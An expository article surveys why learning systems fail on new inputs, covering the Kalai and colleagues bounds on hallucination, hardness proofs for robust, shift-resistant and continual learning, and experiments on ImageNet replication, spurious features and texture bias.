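Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as who had lunch with whom on a certain day, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 reports of such facts, drawn at random, and 2,000 of them report a fact that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics, implies that about 20% of new reports will be about facts that the data never mentioned. Intuitively, a fifth of the existing reports are about facts that no other report mentions, and a new report drawn the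 same way is about as likely to be.

Now suppose the model is calibrated, meaning the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. It then has to put about 20% of its probability on statements that were not in its training data. For arbitrary facts, plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the model cannot distinguish them. Nearly all the new statements it produces will be false, so its rate of false statements is at least about 20%, minus corrections for imperfect calibration and sample size.

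The bound applies to every architecture and any amount of computing, but only to calibrated models. A program that repeats training sentences word for word never states a new falsehood, but it is badly calibrated because it gives zero probability to every true sentence it hasn't seen. It would also be of little use as a language model. The theorem therefore establishes a conflict between calibration and avoiding new falsehoods. Ordinary training favours calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

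Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They compare producing valid statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, where half the test statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. Up to correction terms, a model's error rate when producing text is at least twice its error rate when judging. If judgments based on a model's probabilities would be wrong for 10% of the test statements, the model must produce errors at least about 20% of the time. The judging errors can come from missing information, but also from a poor architecture or an intractable problem, so this part of the bound covers several of the five sources.

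For arbitrary facts, missing information again sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model can avoid these false answers by answering only when it has enough evidence and otherwise saying that it doesn't know, although it still lacks the facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers rarely get such models because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

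## Proofs about computation: errors that follow from limited computing time

Some errors remain even when the training data are enough to determine the right rule, because finding the rule takes too long. Suppose a learner must find the right rule among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. If each example rules out about half of the wrong rules that remain, a little over 100 examples are enough. But if the only method is to test the rules one at a time, a machine that tests 10¹⁵ per second could need about 40 million years.

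### Why the same limits apply to brains and chips

A fast method, as defined earlier, runs in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most some fixed power of the problem's size n. An exponential method's running time is multiplied by a fixed factor each time n grows by a fixed amount. With n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. On a computer a million times faster, the second method could handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time.

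The distinction between polynomial and exponential time is thought to be the same for all ordinary hardware. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, any ordinary physical computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If a network of neurons could solve a problem in n² steps, and a chip needed the cube of that number to simulate it, the chip would take n⁶ steps, which is much slower but still polynomial. A problem that takes exponential time on every chip must therefore also take exponential time on neurons, because otherwise a chip could solve it faster by simulating them. The brain's roughly 86 billion neurons work at the same time, but for a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, this would add only about 36 to the largest feasible n.

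The thesis is an unproven claim about physics, and quantum computers may be an exception. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum method that factors large numbers in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers can do. There is no good evidence that brains learn by quantum computation, so the exception matters more for future machines than for comparing brains with current chips. Even a polynomial slowdown can matter a great deal in practice, because one learner may need years to avoid an error that another can avoid in seconds.

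Nobody knows how to prove that the problems below take exponential time on every ordinary computer. Researchers instead prove that a problem is hard for a restricted class of methods, or that a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to another problem that experts believe is hard.

### A task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Bubeck and colleagues prove their theorem about adversarial examples for a restricted class of learning methods, those that fit the statistical query model. In this model, a learner chooses a function of an example and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over all examples, accurate to within τ. It could learn, for instance, roughly what share of "yes" examples have a first coordinate above 2, but it never sees individual examples. Most known learning methods fit this model, including gradient descent, which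 at each step uses only the average effect of each weight on the error. About T/τ² real examples are enough to answer T queries, so about 10 million are enough for 1,000 queries with τ = 0.01.

The construction starts with two distributions on a line that have no points in common but share several simple averages. For example, suppose class A takes the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, while class B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and +√3 with probability 1/6 each. In both classes, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 0, 1 and 0. These averages are called moments, and the standard bell curve has the same first three. The classes differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. With more points per class, Bubeck and colleagues can match as many moments as they like, though the gaps between the classes get narrower. They also blur each point slightly to make the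 distributions smooth.

They then hide these distributions along a few randomly chosen directions in a space of d dimensions. Along each of these directions, examples of the first class follow A and examples of the second class follow B. In all the other directions, both classes follow the same bell curve. Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify an example by measuring it along them. Using several directions also moves the classes further apart, so that a small change to an example can't move it from one class to the other.

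A learner that doesn't know the hidden directions has little to guide its search for them. In every direction, the matched moments of both classes equal those of a bell curve. Higher moments differ noticeably only in directions close to the hidden ones. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many possible sets of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a query that would detect one set reveals almost nothing about the rest.

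So far, the task is hard to learn even without an opponent. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one more coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. The finished task has three properties:

- A learner can quickly find an accurate rule, because a single cut on the extra coordinate separates the classes.
- About d examples contain enough information to find a robust rule. A learner with unlimited time could ignore the extra coordinate, try every possible set of hidden directions and keep the one that fits best.
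- No statistical query learner can find a robust rule quickly. If the opponent may change an example by more than ρ, he can erase the difference in the extra coordinate, and the learner has to find the hidden directions. This takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

The best rule for a task can withstand much larger changes than any rule a fast learner can find. For any fixed distance, some task of this kind has a rule that withstands changes up to that distance, while ρ can be arbitrarily small. The distance is still small compared with the length of the examples, which is around √d.

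The theorem covers only learners that use statistical queries, which excludes some fast learners, such as nearest neighbour, that use individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect nearest neighbour to fail too, because an example's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions. They also noted that the only problems known in 2018 to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other methods involved solving linear equations over finite number systems. Diakonikolas and Kane found an exception closer to this task in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021). They showed that a method from number theory quickly finds a hidden direction if the distribution along it is almost exactly confined to separate points. The blur in Bubeck and colleagues' task seems too large for that method, but the exception shows why a proof about statistical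 queries is weaker than a proof about all fast learners.

### A version based on cryptography

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction to statistical queries. Its result covers every polynomial-time learner on an ordinary computer, but it relies on a cryptographic assumption.

In their task, one class consists of random strings of bits and the other of strings from a pseudo-random generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The generator uses a large number N, the product of two primes. Telling the two classes apart is easy with the primes, but no fast method can do it without them, assuming there is no fast way to recognise which numbers are squares in arithmetic modulo N.

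A very robust rule exists because the generated strings are rare. If the seeds have 100 bits and the strings have 1,000, at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings come from the generator. A random string almost always differs from all of them in at least 300 places, so an opponent could flip nearly 150 bits in a string from either class without making the classes overlap. Identifying the rule takes only about as many examples as there are bits in N, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

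As in the earlier task, adding a coordinate that contains the answer makes ordinary learning easy but leaves robust learning hard. A quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm would find the primes and solve the task, so the result is universal only among learners that run on classical computers.

The same paper adds a case to the original four explanations. A robust rule may exist, and the learner may even have it, but applying it to a single input could take too long. Bubeck and colleagues show this with a generator that has no secret key. The time limit then affects using the rule as well as learning it, so no amount of earlier training would help.

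### Hiding any hard task behind an easy cue

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give a simpler proof in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. It does not restrict the class of learners or rely on a particular cryptographic assumption. They start from any task that is hard to learn in the ordinary way, write each input bit several times, and add one bit that gives the answer. For example, with three copies of each bit, the input 101 with answer 1 becomes 111 000 111 1.

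An ordinary learner reads only the last bit. An opponent who is allowed to flip one bit can make that bit useless, but he can't hide the original input, because at least two of the three copies of every other bit are still correct. A robust rule therefore exists, and learning it is exactly as hard as learning the original task. Using more copies of each bit protects against more flips.

This proof shows more clearly that the difficulty comes from the task, which has an easy cue that the opponent can destroy and a reliable rule that was hard to learn from the start. The same could happen without an opponent. If a mark on the X-rays reveals the diagnosis in training but is missing at a new hospital, a learner has to diagnose from the lungs themselves, and the rule for doing that may be hard to learn.

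Gourdeau and colleagues also question whether a learner with unlimited time could always choose the most robust rule, as Bubeck and colleagues require. To do so, the learner has to check whether any permitted change to a training example would cause an error. If the inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many changes to check, and in general no program can finish. For digital images the number is finite but enormous. If the rule must also match the true answer at each changed input, the learner needs answers that the training data don't include. A learner can sometimes avoid these problems if the true rule is known to be smooth, or the classes are known to be far apart.

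The stricter definition, which requires the true answer at every changed input, can make very simple rules impossible to learn. Suppose the answer is either the first bit or the second bit of the input, and the two are always equal in training. An opponent who flips one bit makes the two rules disagree, so any learner must be vulnerable under at least one of them. As in the two-worlds argument, more computing doesn't help. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that requiring a correct answer everywhere near an input may be asking too much. Some failures that look universal could therefore come from how researchers define success.

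### Learning when the inputs can change in any way

The proofs about information showed that a learner can't guarantee good answers on inputs unlike any in its training data. It can avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a new distribution Q. The true labelling rule is the same for both and belongs to a known class, but Q can be any distribution. The learner may abstain on any input. It may answer wrongly on at most a small share ε of the inputs from Q, and may abstain on at most a share ε of those from P.

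The limit on abstentions applies to the old inputs because Q might have nothing in common with P, so no useful limit is possible on the new ones. If P and Q overlap, the limit on P also helps to limit abstentions on Q. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the share of abstentions on Q is at most ε plus the statistical distance between P and Q. If 30% of a new hospital's X-rays are unlike anything in training and the rest follow the old distribution, a learner with ε = 1% abstains on at most 31% of the hospital's X-rays.

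Abstaining removes the statistical limit, since PQ learning needs at most a fixed power of the number of examples that ordinary learning needs. Kalai and Kanade place the amount of computing it takes between that of two standard problems, noise-free learning and noisy learning. In noise-free learning, all the training labels agree with some rule in the class. In noisy learning, any of the labels may be wrong, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

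They prove that PQ learning is equivalent in difficulty to a third problem, reliable learning. Here the labels can also be wrong, but the learner must mainly avoid one kind of error, such as false alarms. In that case, it must also catch about as many true cases as the best rule in the class that never raises a false alarm.

Their method shows how the two problems are connected. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the old data and looks only at the inputs that the classifier labels "no". In this group, the true answer is almost always "no" for old inputs, but it is "yes" for any new input that the classifier gets wrong. The class therefore contains at least one rule, the true one, that separates the misclassified new inputs from the old inputs. A reliable learner can find such a rule, and the method abstains wherever the rule answers "yes". It repeats this until it can find no more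 misclassified inputs, and then does the same for the inputs labelled "yes".

The evidence for the position of PQ learning comes from simple classes of rules. A parity rule asks whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. A conjunction asks whether several conditions are all true. A halfspace is a linear classifier, which divides the input space with one flat boundary.

| Rule to learn | Noise-free learning | PQ learning | Noisy learning |
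|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fast | Fast | No fast method known; some cryptography relies on this |
| Conjunction | Fast | A fast method would solve a problem that has been open for decades | At least as hard as PQ learning |
| Halfspace | Fast | A fast method would also learn combinations of many halfspaces | At least as hard as PQ learning |

The open problem for conjunctions is learning rules of the form "this group of conditions holds, or that group, or that one". The parity result suggests that PQ learning is easier than noisy learning, and the conjunction result suggests that it is harder than noise-free learning. Both conclusions assume that the open problems are hard.

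### Testing for harmful change

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner instead makes one decision about the whole set of new inputs. It either rejects them all or accepts them all and gives a rule with an error of at most ε on them. It has to accept if the distribution hasn't changed. This looks easier than PQ learning, because the learner doesn't have to identify which inputs are the problem. Fast algorithms exist for halfspaces when the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian.

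Without such an assumption, TDS learning is no easier than PQ learning. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any fast TDS learner into a fast PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts the new data, the PQ learner can use its rule and never abstain. If the TDS learner rejects the data, the rejection gives information about how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

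Suppose the learner receives 100 inputs, and accepts 99% of the time when they are all old but only 69% of the time when they are all new. Replacing the old inputs with new ones one at a time must lower the chance of acceptance by at least 0.3 percentage points at some step. At that step, the learner's decision depends slightly on whether a single input is old or new. Klivans and colleagues' algorithm uses many of these weak signals to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only new inputs, and keeps dividing mixed regions until the TDS learner accepts or one kind of input dominates.

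TDS learning of halfspaces with an error of ε is at least as hard as learning rules that combine a number of halfspaces proportional to 1/ε. Nobody knows a fast way to learn combinations of even two halfspaces when the inputs can follow any distribution. Detecting quickly whether a change is harmful therefore requires assumptions about the training data.

The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the learner can ask questions. Klivans and colleagues let it choose any inputs and receive the right answers before it sees any of the new data. In the simplest case, where the cut passes through the centre of the space, the learner draws random points around the centre and asks which side of the cut each is on. It then reflects the points on one side through the centre and averages all the points. The resulting vector is almost exactly perpendicular to the cut, so the learner knows approximately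 where the cut is and can answer safely for any input that isn't too close to it.

Most of the training inputs might be close to the cut, so the method stretches the space to move a reasonable share of them away from it, then makes more queries. In n dimensions, each round settles at least 1/(4n) of the remaining training inputs. With n = 10, about 210 rounds leave at most 0.5% of them unsettled. On new data, the learner answers wherever one of these rounds provides a safe answer and abstains elsewhere.

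This shows that the limit applies to learners that passively receive examples, not to every learner facing the same mismatch. But the method needs answers for arbitrary points. A random point in the space of X-ray images looks like static, and a radiologist couldn't say whether it shows pneumonia. An animal can also test its environment by acting on it, but only in physically possible ways.

### Finding what stays the same across environments

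A learner might also avoid spurious features by comparing several training environments. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels. If 95% of the animals appear on their usual background in one set of photographs but only 70% do in another, the background is an unstable cue, while body shape predicts the animal equally well in both sets.

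The learner has to find a group of features whose best linear predictor is the same in every environment. Existing methods can do this with about as much data as ordinary regression needs, but those that work in general search every possible group. Thirty features can form about a billion groups, and 100 can form about 10³⁰.

Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable group exists is NP-hard, even with linear predictors, two environments and unlimited data. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

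The proof by Gu and colleagues uses 3SAT, an NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The three variables in a clause can take eight combinations of values, seven of which satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each satisfying combination of each clause, plus one extra feature for the whole formula, so a formula with nine clauses gives 64 features.

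The proof then uses two environments. In the first, the features are uncorrelated and equally related to the target, so the best predictor for any group gives every feature in it a weight of 1. In the second, two features are correlated if they conflict, either because they belong to the same clause or because one makes a letter true and the other makes it false. The numbers are chosen so that weights of 1 are also best in the second environment only if the group contains the extra feature, no conflicting pairs, and exactly as many other features as there are clauses. The other features in such a group include one from each clause, and together they give a consistent choice of true and false that satisfies the formula. A learner that could always find stable groups quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

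The problem remains hard even when there is at most one stable group, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing between many solutions. It also remains hard when the learner only has to get reasonably close to a stable predictor, whereas for many other hard problems in statistics, fast methods give a decent approximation.

Gu and colleagues therefore propose a method that solves an easier problem. For each feature, it looks for the most stable group of at most k features that includes it. The less stable this group is, the more the method penalises the feature. The computing time is manageable when k is small, but the method is guaranteed to find the stable predictor only if every feature in it also belongs to a stable group of at most k features. Raising k weakens this condition but increases the computing time. A second setting controls the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is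 weak, the method keeps some unstable features, which improves predictions as long as conditions don't change too much.

They tested the method by predicting the daily returns of two property companies' shares from 199 other numbers, mostly the returns of other companies on the same day and the day before. With k = 2 there are 19,900 groups to check, compared with about 10⁶⁰ without a limit. They trained it on two periods of 100 days and measured its performance in four later periods. In the worst of these, it explained on average 13% of the variation for one company and 5% for the other. The best of the four competing methods explained 5% for the first company, and all four did worse than a constant prediction for the second. This suggests that solving the easier problem can be useful. It doesn't show that the method found the stable features, because nobody knows which features of the stock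 market are stable.

### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

Computing limits also apply to interference, where later learning damages earlier learning. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-hard*, consider a learner that trains on a series of tasks and can't go back to earlier data. Each task has a set of acceptable weight settings. An optimal learner always finds a setting that is acceptable for every task so far, if one exists.

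They prove that this is NP-hard in general, and 3SAT suggests why. Let each task be one clause, and let the learner's settings assign true or false to each variable. Each clause is easy to satisfy by itself, but a learner that could always satisfy all the clauses it has been given would solve 3SAT.

The learner also needs what Knoblauch and colleagues call perfect memory. Suppose settings 1 and 2 are both acceptable for the first task, and the learner picks setting 1. If only settings 2 and 3 are acceptable for the second task, the learner should switch to setting 2, but it can do so reliably only if it has kept a record that setting 2 was also acceptable for the first. In general, it must store enough information to work out all the settings that are still acceptable, which can be nearly as much information as the old data. Knoblauch and colleagues use this to explain why methods that store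 and replay old examples often work better than methods that only discourage changes to important weights.

Of the two parts of the result, only the memory requirement is specific to learning in sequence. A learner that trains on all the tasks at once may face the same NP-hard search, and so the same time limit. The memory requirement applies to brains as well, but it doesn't determine how much a learner with limited memory forgets, or which tasks it forgets. It also doesn't imply that forgetting is unavoidable for the tasks that people and networks actually learn, since the acceptable settings for those tasks may overlap in ways that are easy to find.

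### From constructed tasks to natural ones

All of these results are about tasks that someone designed to be hard. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. But programs regularly solve practical 3SAT formulas with many thousands of variables, because those formulas have structure that the worst cases lack. The statistical query and cryptographic results are stronger in that they apply to randomly drawn examples, but their tasks are still artificial. No one has found hidden directions with matched moments in photographs. Bubeck and colleagues call the extension to natural data the most important open question for their thesis, and point out that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

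A network's failure on a natural task is weak evidence that the task is computationally hard. People's successes are more informative, because if people reliably avoid an error, either the task isn't one of the hard cases or they have information the network lacks.

Someone who knows the two primes can quickly solve the cryptographic task, which is otherwise infeasible when the primes are about 1,000 bits each. The human genome has about six billion bits, so it could easily hold a key of that size for recognising objects. The theorem is about learners that start without such a key, so a person born with one would not be a counterexample.

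But evolution would have had to find the key, and it is also a physical process with limited time. Even 10⁴⁰ trials would cover only about 2¹³³ candidates. Evolution could have completed a long but polynomial search, or found the key step by step if partial keys were useful. If the search were exponential and partial keys were useless, as in the cryptographic task, evolution would probably have failed too. An inherited head start is therefore a good explanation for why people learn faster than networks, but not for how they could solve an exponentially hard task.

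People also get information that a set of labelled photographs doesn't contain, because they see objects move, handle them and ask what they are. The result for halfspaces shows that a problem with no known fast method can become easy when the learner can ask questions. So people could succeed even if there is a real computational limit on learning from labelled photographs alone, and a machine with the same opportunities might also avoid the error.

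## Experiments that change the learning program and keep the data

To find out which errors depend on the learning program, researchers have trained many different programs on the same data.

### One line for many programs

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years it was the main test of progress in computer vision. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website around the same time as the originals, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

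Classifiers' accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs closely followed a linear formula, about 1.11 times their old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a score of 80% on the old test corresponded to about 69% on the new one. The best network of 2018 lost 10.7 points. AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom in 2012, lost 12.5, and a method that predates deep networks lost 11.0. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was almost exactly on the line formed by the others.

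The later classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the earlier ones. If the losses came from researchers tuning their classifiers to the old test sets over the years, the later ones should have lost more, because they had gone through more tuning.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each photograph has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the skill minus the difficulty. Suppose this chance is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of that difference, and the old photographs have a difficulty of 0 and the new ones 0.4. A classifier with a skill of 1 then drops from 84% accuracy on the old photographs to 73% on the new ones, and one with a skill of 2 drops from 98% to 95%. In this model the learning program determines only where a classifier lies on the line, which is set by the environment.

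Much of the ImageNet loss came from how the new photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten workers whether each photograph showed its category, and picked new photographs with about the same approval rates as the old ones. With so few workers, the rates are noisy. Photographs straight from the website are mostly less clear than ImageNet's, so one that scores 80% is more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to have a true rate below 80%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the rates again with 40 workers per photograph and found averages of 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new photographs were harder than the first measurements had suggested. Correcting for this left only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained, give or take 1.5. The correction doesn't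 change the finding that very different classifiers lost accuracy together.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, including nearest neighbour, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and compare them with one another). On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, a single line relating original accuracy to new accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in new accuracy across 1,060 models, after a standard rescaling. On satellite images from later years, a line accounted for 98.4%. Training a classifier on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 images lowered its accuracy on both the original and rebuilt tests, but it stayed on the same line.

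Nearest neighbour doesn't learn by gradient descent, so this is better evidence than agreement among networks. But all these classifiers learned from the same photographs, and people who didn't learn from them seem not to lose accuracy. Recht and colleagues found that average human accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change significantly between the old images and the new ones that were hardest for the classifiers.

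Changing the training data can also move a classifier off the line. CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the web, lost much less accuracy on altered ImageNet tests than the line predicts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of program on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, and the advantage disappeared, which showed that it had come from the variety of the web images.

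A more recent paper, *CLIMP* (2026), reports some benefit from changing the architecture. It describes CLIP-type models built on Mamba, a design that reads its input in sequence and keeps a running summary. The better version beat the best transformer by an average of 2.0 points over five altered ImageNet tests, although the transformer did best on two of them. The paper concludes that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. But the lead is small and average accuracy is only 35.2%, so most of the errors remain.

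### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found environments where a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new data. In one task, classifiers look for tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, which stains and photographs its samples differently. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Much of this variation remained after the researchers averaged each model's score over ten training runs, so both the choice of program and chance affected the results. Adding strong random distortions to the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

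The relation between accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy in new ones can also be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious feature and many of the labels had been corrupted. Among networks that trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, those that did better in familiar conditions did worse in new ones. The usual positive relation returned when training stopped earlier, the networks had fewer units, or there was a stronger penalty on large weights. The images and labels were the same, so the reversal depended on the learning program.

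Sanyal and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier. To memorise a wrong label, the classifier has to use features that are irrelevant to the task, because the relevant ones point to the right answer. Suppose it gives a typical image a score of +1 and gives each of 200 irrelevant features a weight of 0.01. If a new environment shifts each of those features by one unit against the classifier, the score falls to -1 and the answer flips. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the score changes by only about 0.14. The answer flips only if the shifts line up at least partly against the learned weights. More data can make the problem worse, since a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

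Spurious features also make it hard to predict a drop in performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting how well a classifier will perform in a new environment. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups carried strong spurious correlations and worked much better on subgroups without them.

### Why a sufficient cue is not enough

Any learner that maximises training accuracy will use a spurious feature if it adds information that the stable cue lacks. But networks also use spurious features when the stable cue is sufficient by itself. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, explain why, using linear classifiers on tasks made as easy as possible. In these tasks, the stable cue always determines the answer, and the spurious feature takes only two values and is unrelated to the stable cue within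 each class. They identify two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

In the earlier example of cows and camels, suppose that 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand. The shape of a clearly visible cow counts as +1 and that of a clearly visible camel as −1. In one photograph in 20, the animal is hard to make out, and its shape counts as only +0.2 for a cow or −0.2 for a camel. Grass counts as +1 and sand as −1. The classifier multiplies the shape and background values each by its own weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the sum is positive.

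If 95 of 100 photographs of cows are taken on grass and five on sand, and each has a 5% chance of being hard to make out, then about five of the photographs on grass will be hard to make out, and there is a 77% chance that none of those on sand will be. The geometric skew is this tendency of the larger group to contain more of the rare, difficult cases merely because it is larger.

Given enough time, and under certain conditions, gradient descent approaches the smallest weights that give every training photograph a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to give a hard photograph that score, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. A classifier that also uses the background can have weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background. A hard cow on grass then scores 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and a clear cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. The overall size of these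 weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 1.8 instead of 5, so gradient descent approaches them. But a hard cow on sand scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier mislabels it as a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on how much such a classifier relies on the background. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the mismatched photographs by shape, divided by the size needed to classify all the photographs by shape. The weight on the background lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the example, r is 1/5 and the bounds are 0.11 and 4. As the mismatched photographs become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises towards 1. If they are as common and as varied as the others, r is close to 1 and the upper bound is close to 0.

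The statistical skew arises even if every photograph is clear. The smallest sufficient weights are then 1 for shape and 0 for background, but gradient descent takes a very long time to approach that balance. It starts with both weights at zero, where every photograph has an equal influence. All of them raise the weight on shape, while 95% raise the weight on background and 5% lower it, so the background weight rises 0.9 times as fast as the shape weight.

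Later in training, the mismatched photographs limit the weight on the background, because their lower scores give them larger penalties. With the penalty that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, which shrinks exponentially as the score grows, the weight on the background settles near 1.5. The weight on shape keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. By that calculation, the background has 20% of the influence of shape after about 3,600 units of time, and 10% after about 5.7 million. The classifier still labels a clear cow on sand correctly, and fails only if the background is much more pronounced than in training or the shape much fainter.

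To test whether the statistical skew affects real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a matching spurious feature and the other with a mismatched one. They trained one network on this balanced set and a second after repeating the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it cannot cause a geometric skew. The second network relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

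### Would another learning rule escape?

In the two-world proofs, two cues fit the training data equally well, so no learner could determine which to use. In the cows and camels example, only shape classifies every training photograph correctly, so a learner that looked for the fewest features that fit all the data would choose shape and avoid the error. A preference for a small sum of weights would not be enough, since 1.67 + 0.67 is less than 5. A learner could avoid the statistical skew by solving for the smallest weights directly or by giving the mismatched photographs more influence. Both kinds of skew are therefore specific to certain learning programs, at least when the labels are reliable. If some labels are wrong, a learner can't reliably distinguish a rare cow on sand from a mislabelled camel.

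Finding a better rule for real data has been harder. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with specialised methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, when done carefully, matched or beat the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews this comparison and attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation. It also notes that performance still drops sharply under real-world changes.

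Specialised rules do help when a cue reverses. Invariant risk minimisation is another method designed to find cues that stay reliable across several training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested it on text classification, with three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets. When the researchers inverted the shortcut, the method beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse in familiar conditions. It also requires information about which environment each example came from, which ordinary training ignores. The error was therefore avoidable, but partly because the better rule used more of the available data.

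Training on more varied examples can have a similar drawback. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two image question-answering models on increasing shares of examples with misleading cues. The models improved on kinds of misleading cue they had not seen but got worse on ordinary images. A cue that misleads in one setting is often useful in another, and a model that stops using it loses that benefit.

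### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A number called the random seed determines a neural network's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees its training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy was about 76%, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it was about 20%, with a standard deviation of around 2.4 points.

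They call this underspecification. The data and the training method do not determine a single rule, so each run produces one of many rules that look equally good in an ordinary test. They found the same pattern in networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks differed from one another more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar cameras.

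If one seed leads to an error and another doesn't, that error is not universal, and the architecture did not make it necessary. The average loss of accuracy could still be universal, because all 50 networks did badly on pixelated photographs and the seed explains only the differences between them. More recent networks trained on more data do better on such tests, but D'Amour and colleagues already saw variation between seeds in a network first trained on a far larger collection of images.

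### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22% of the time.

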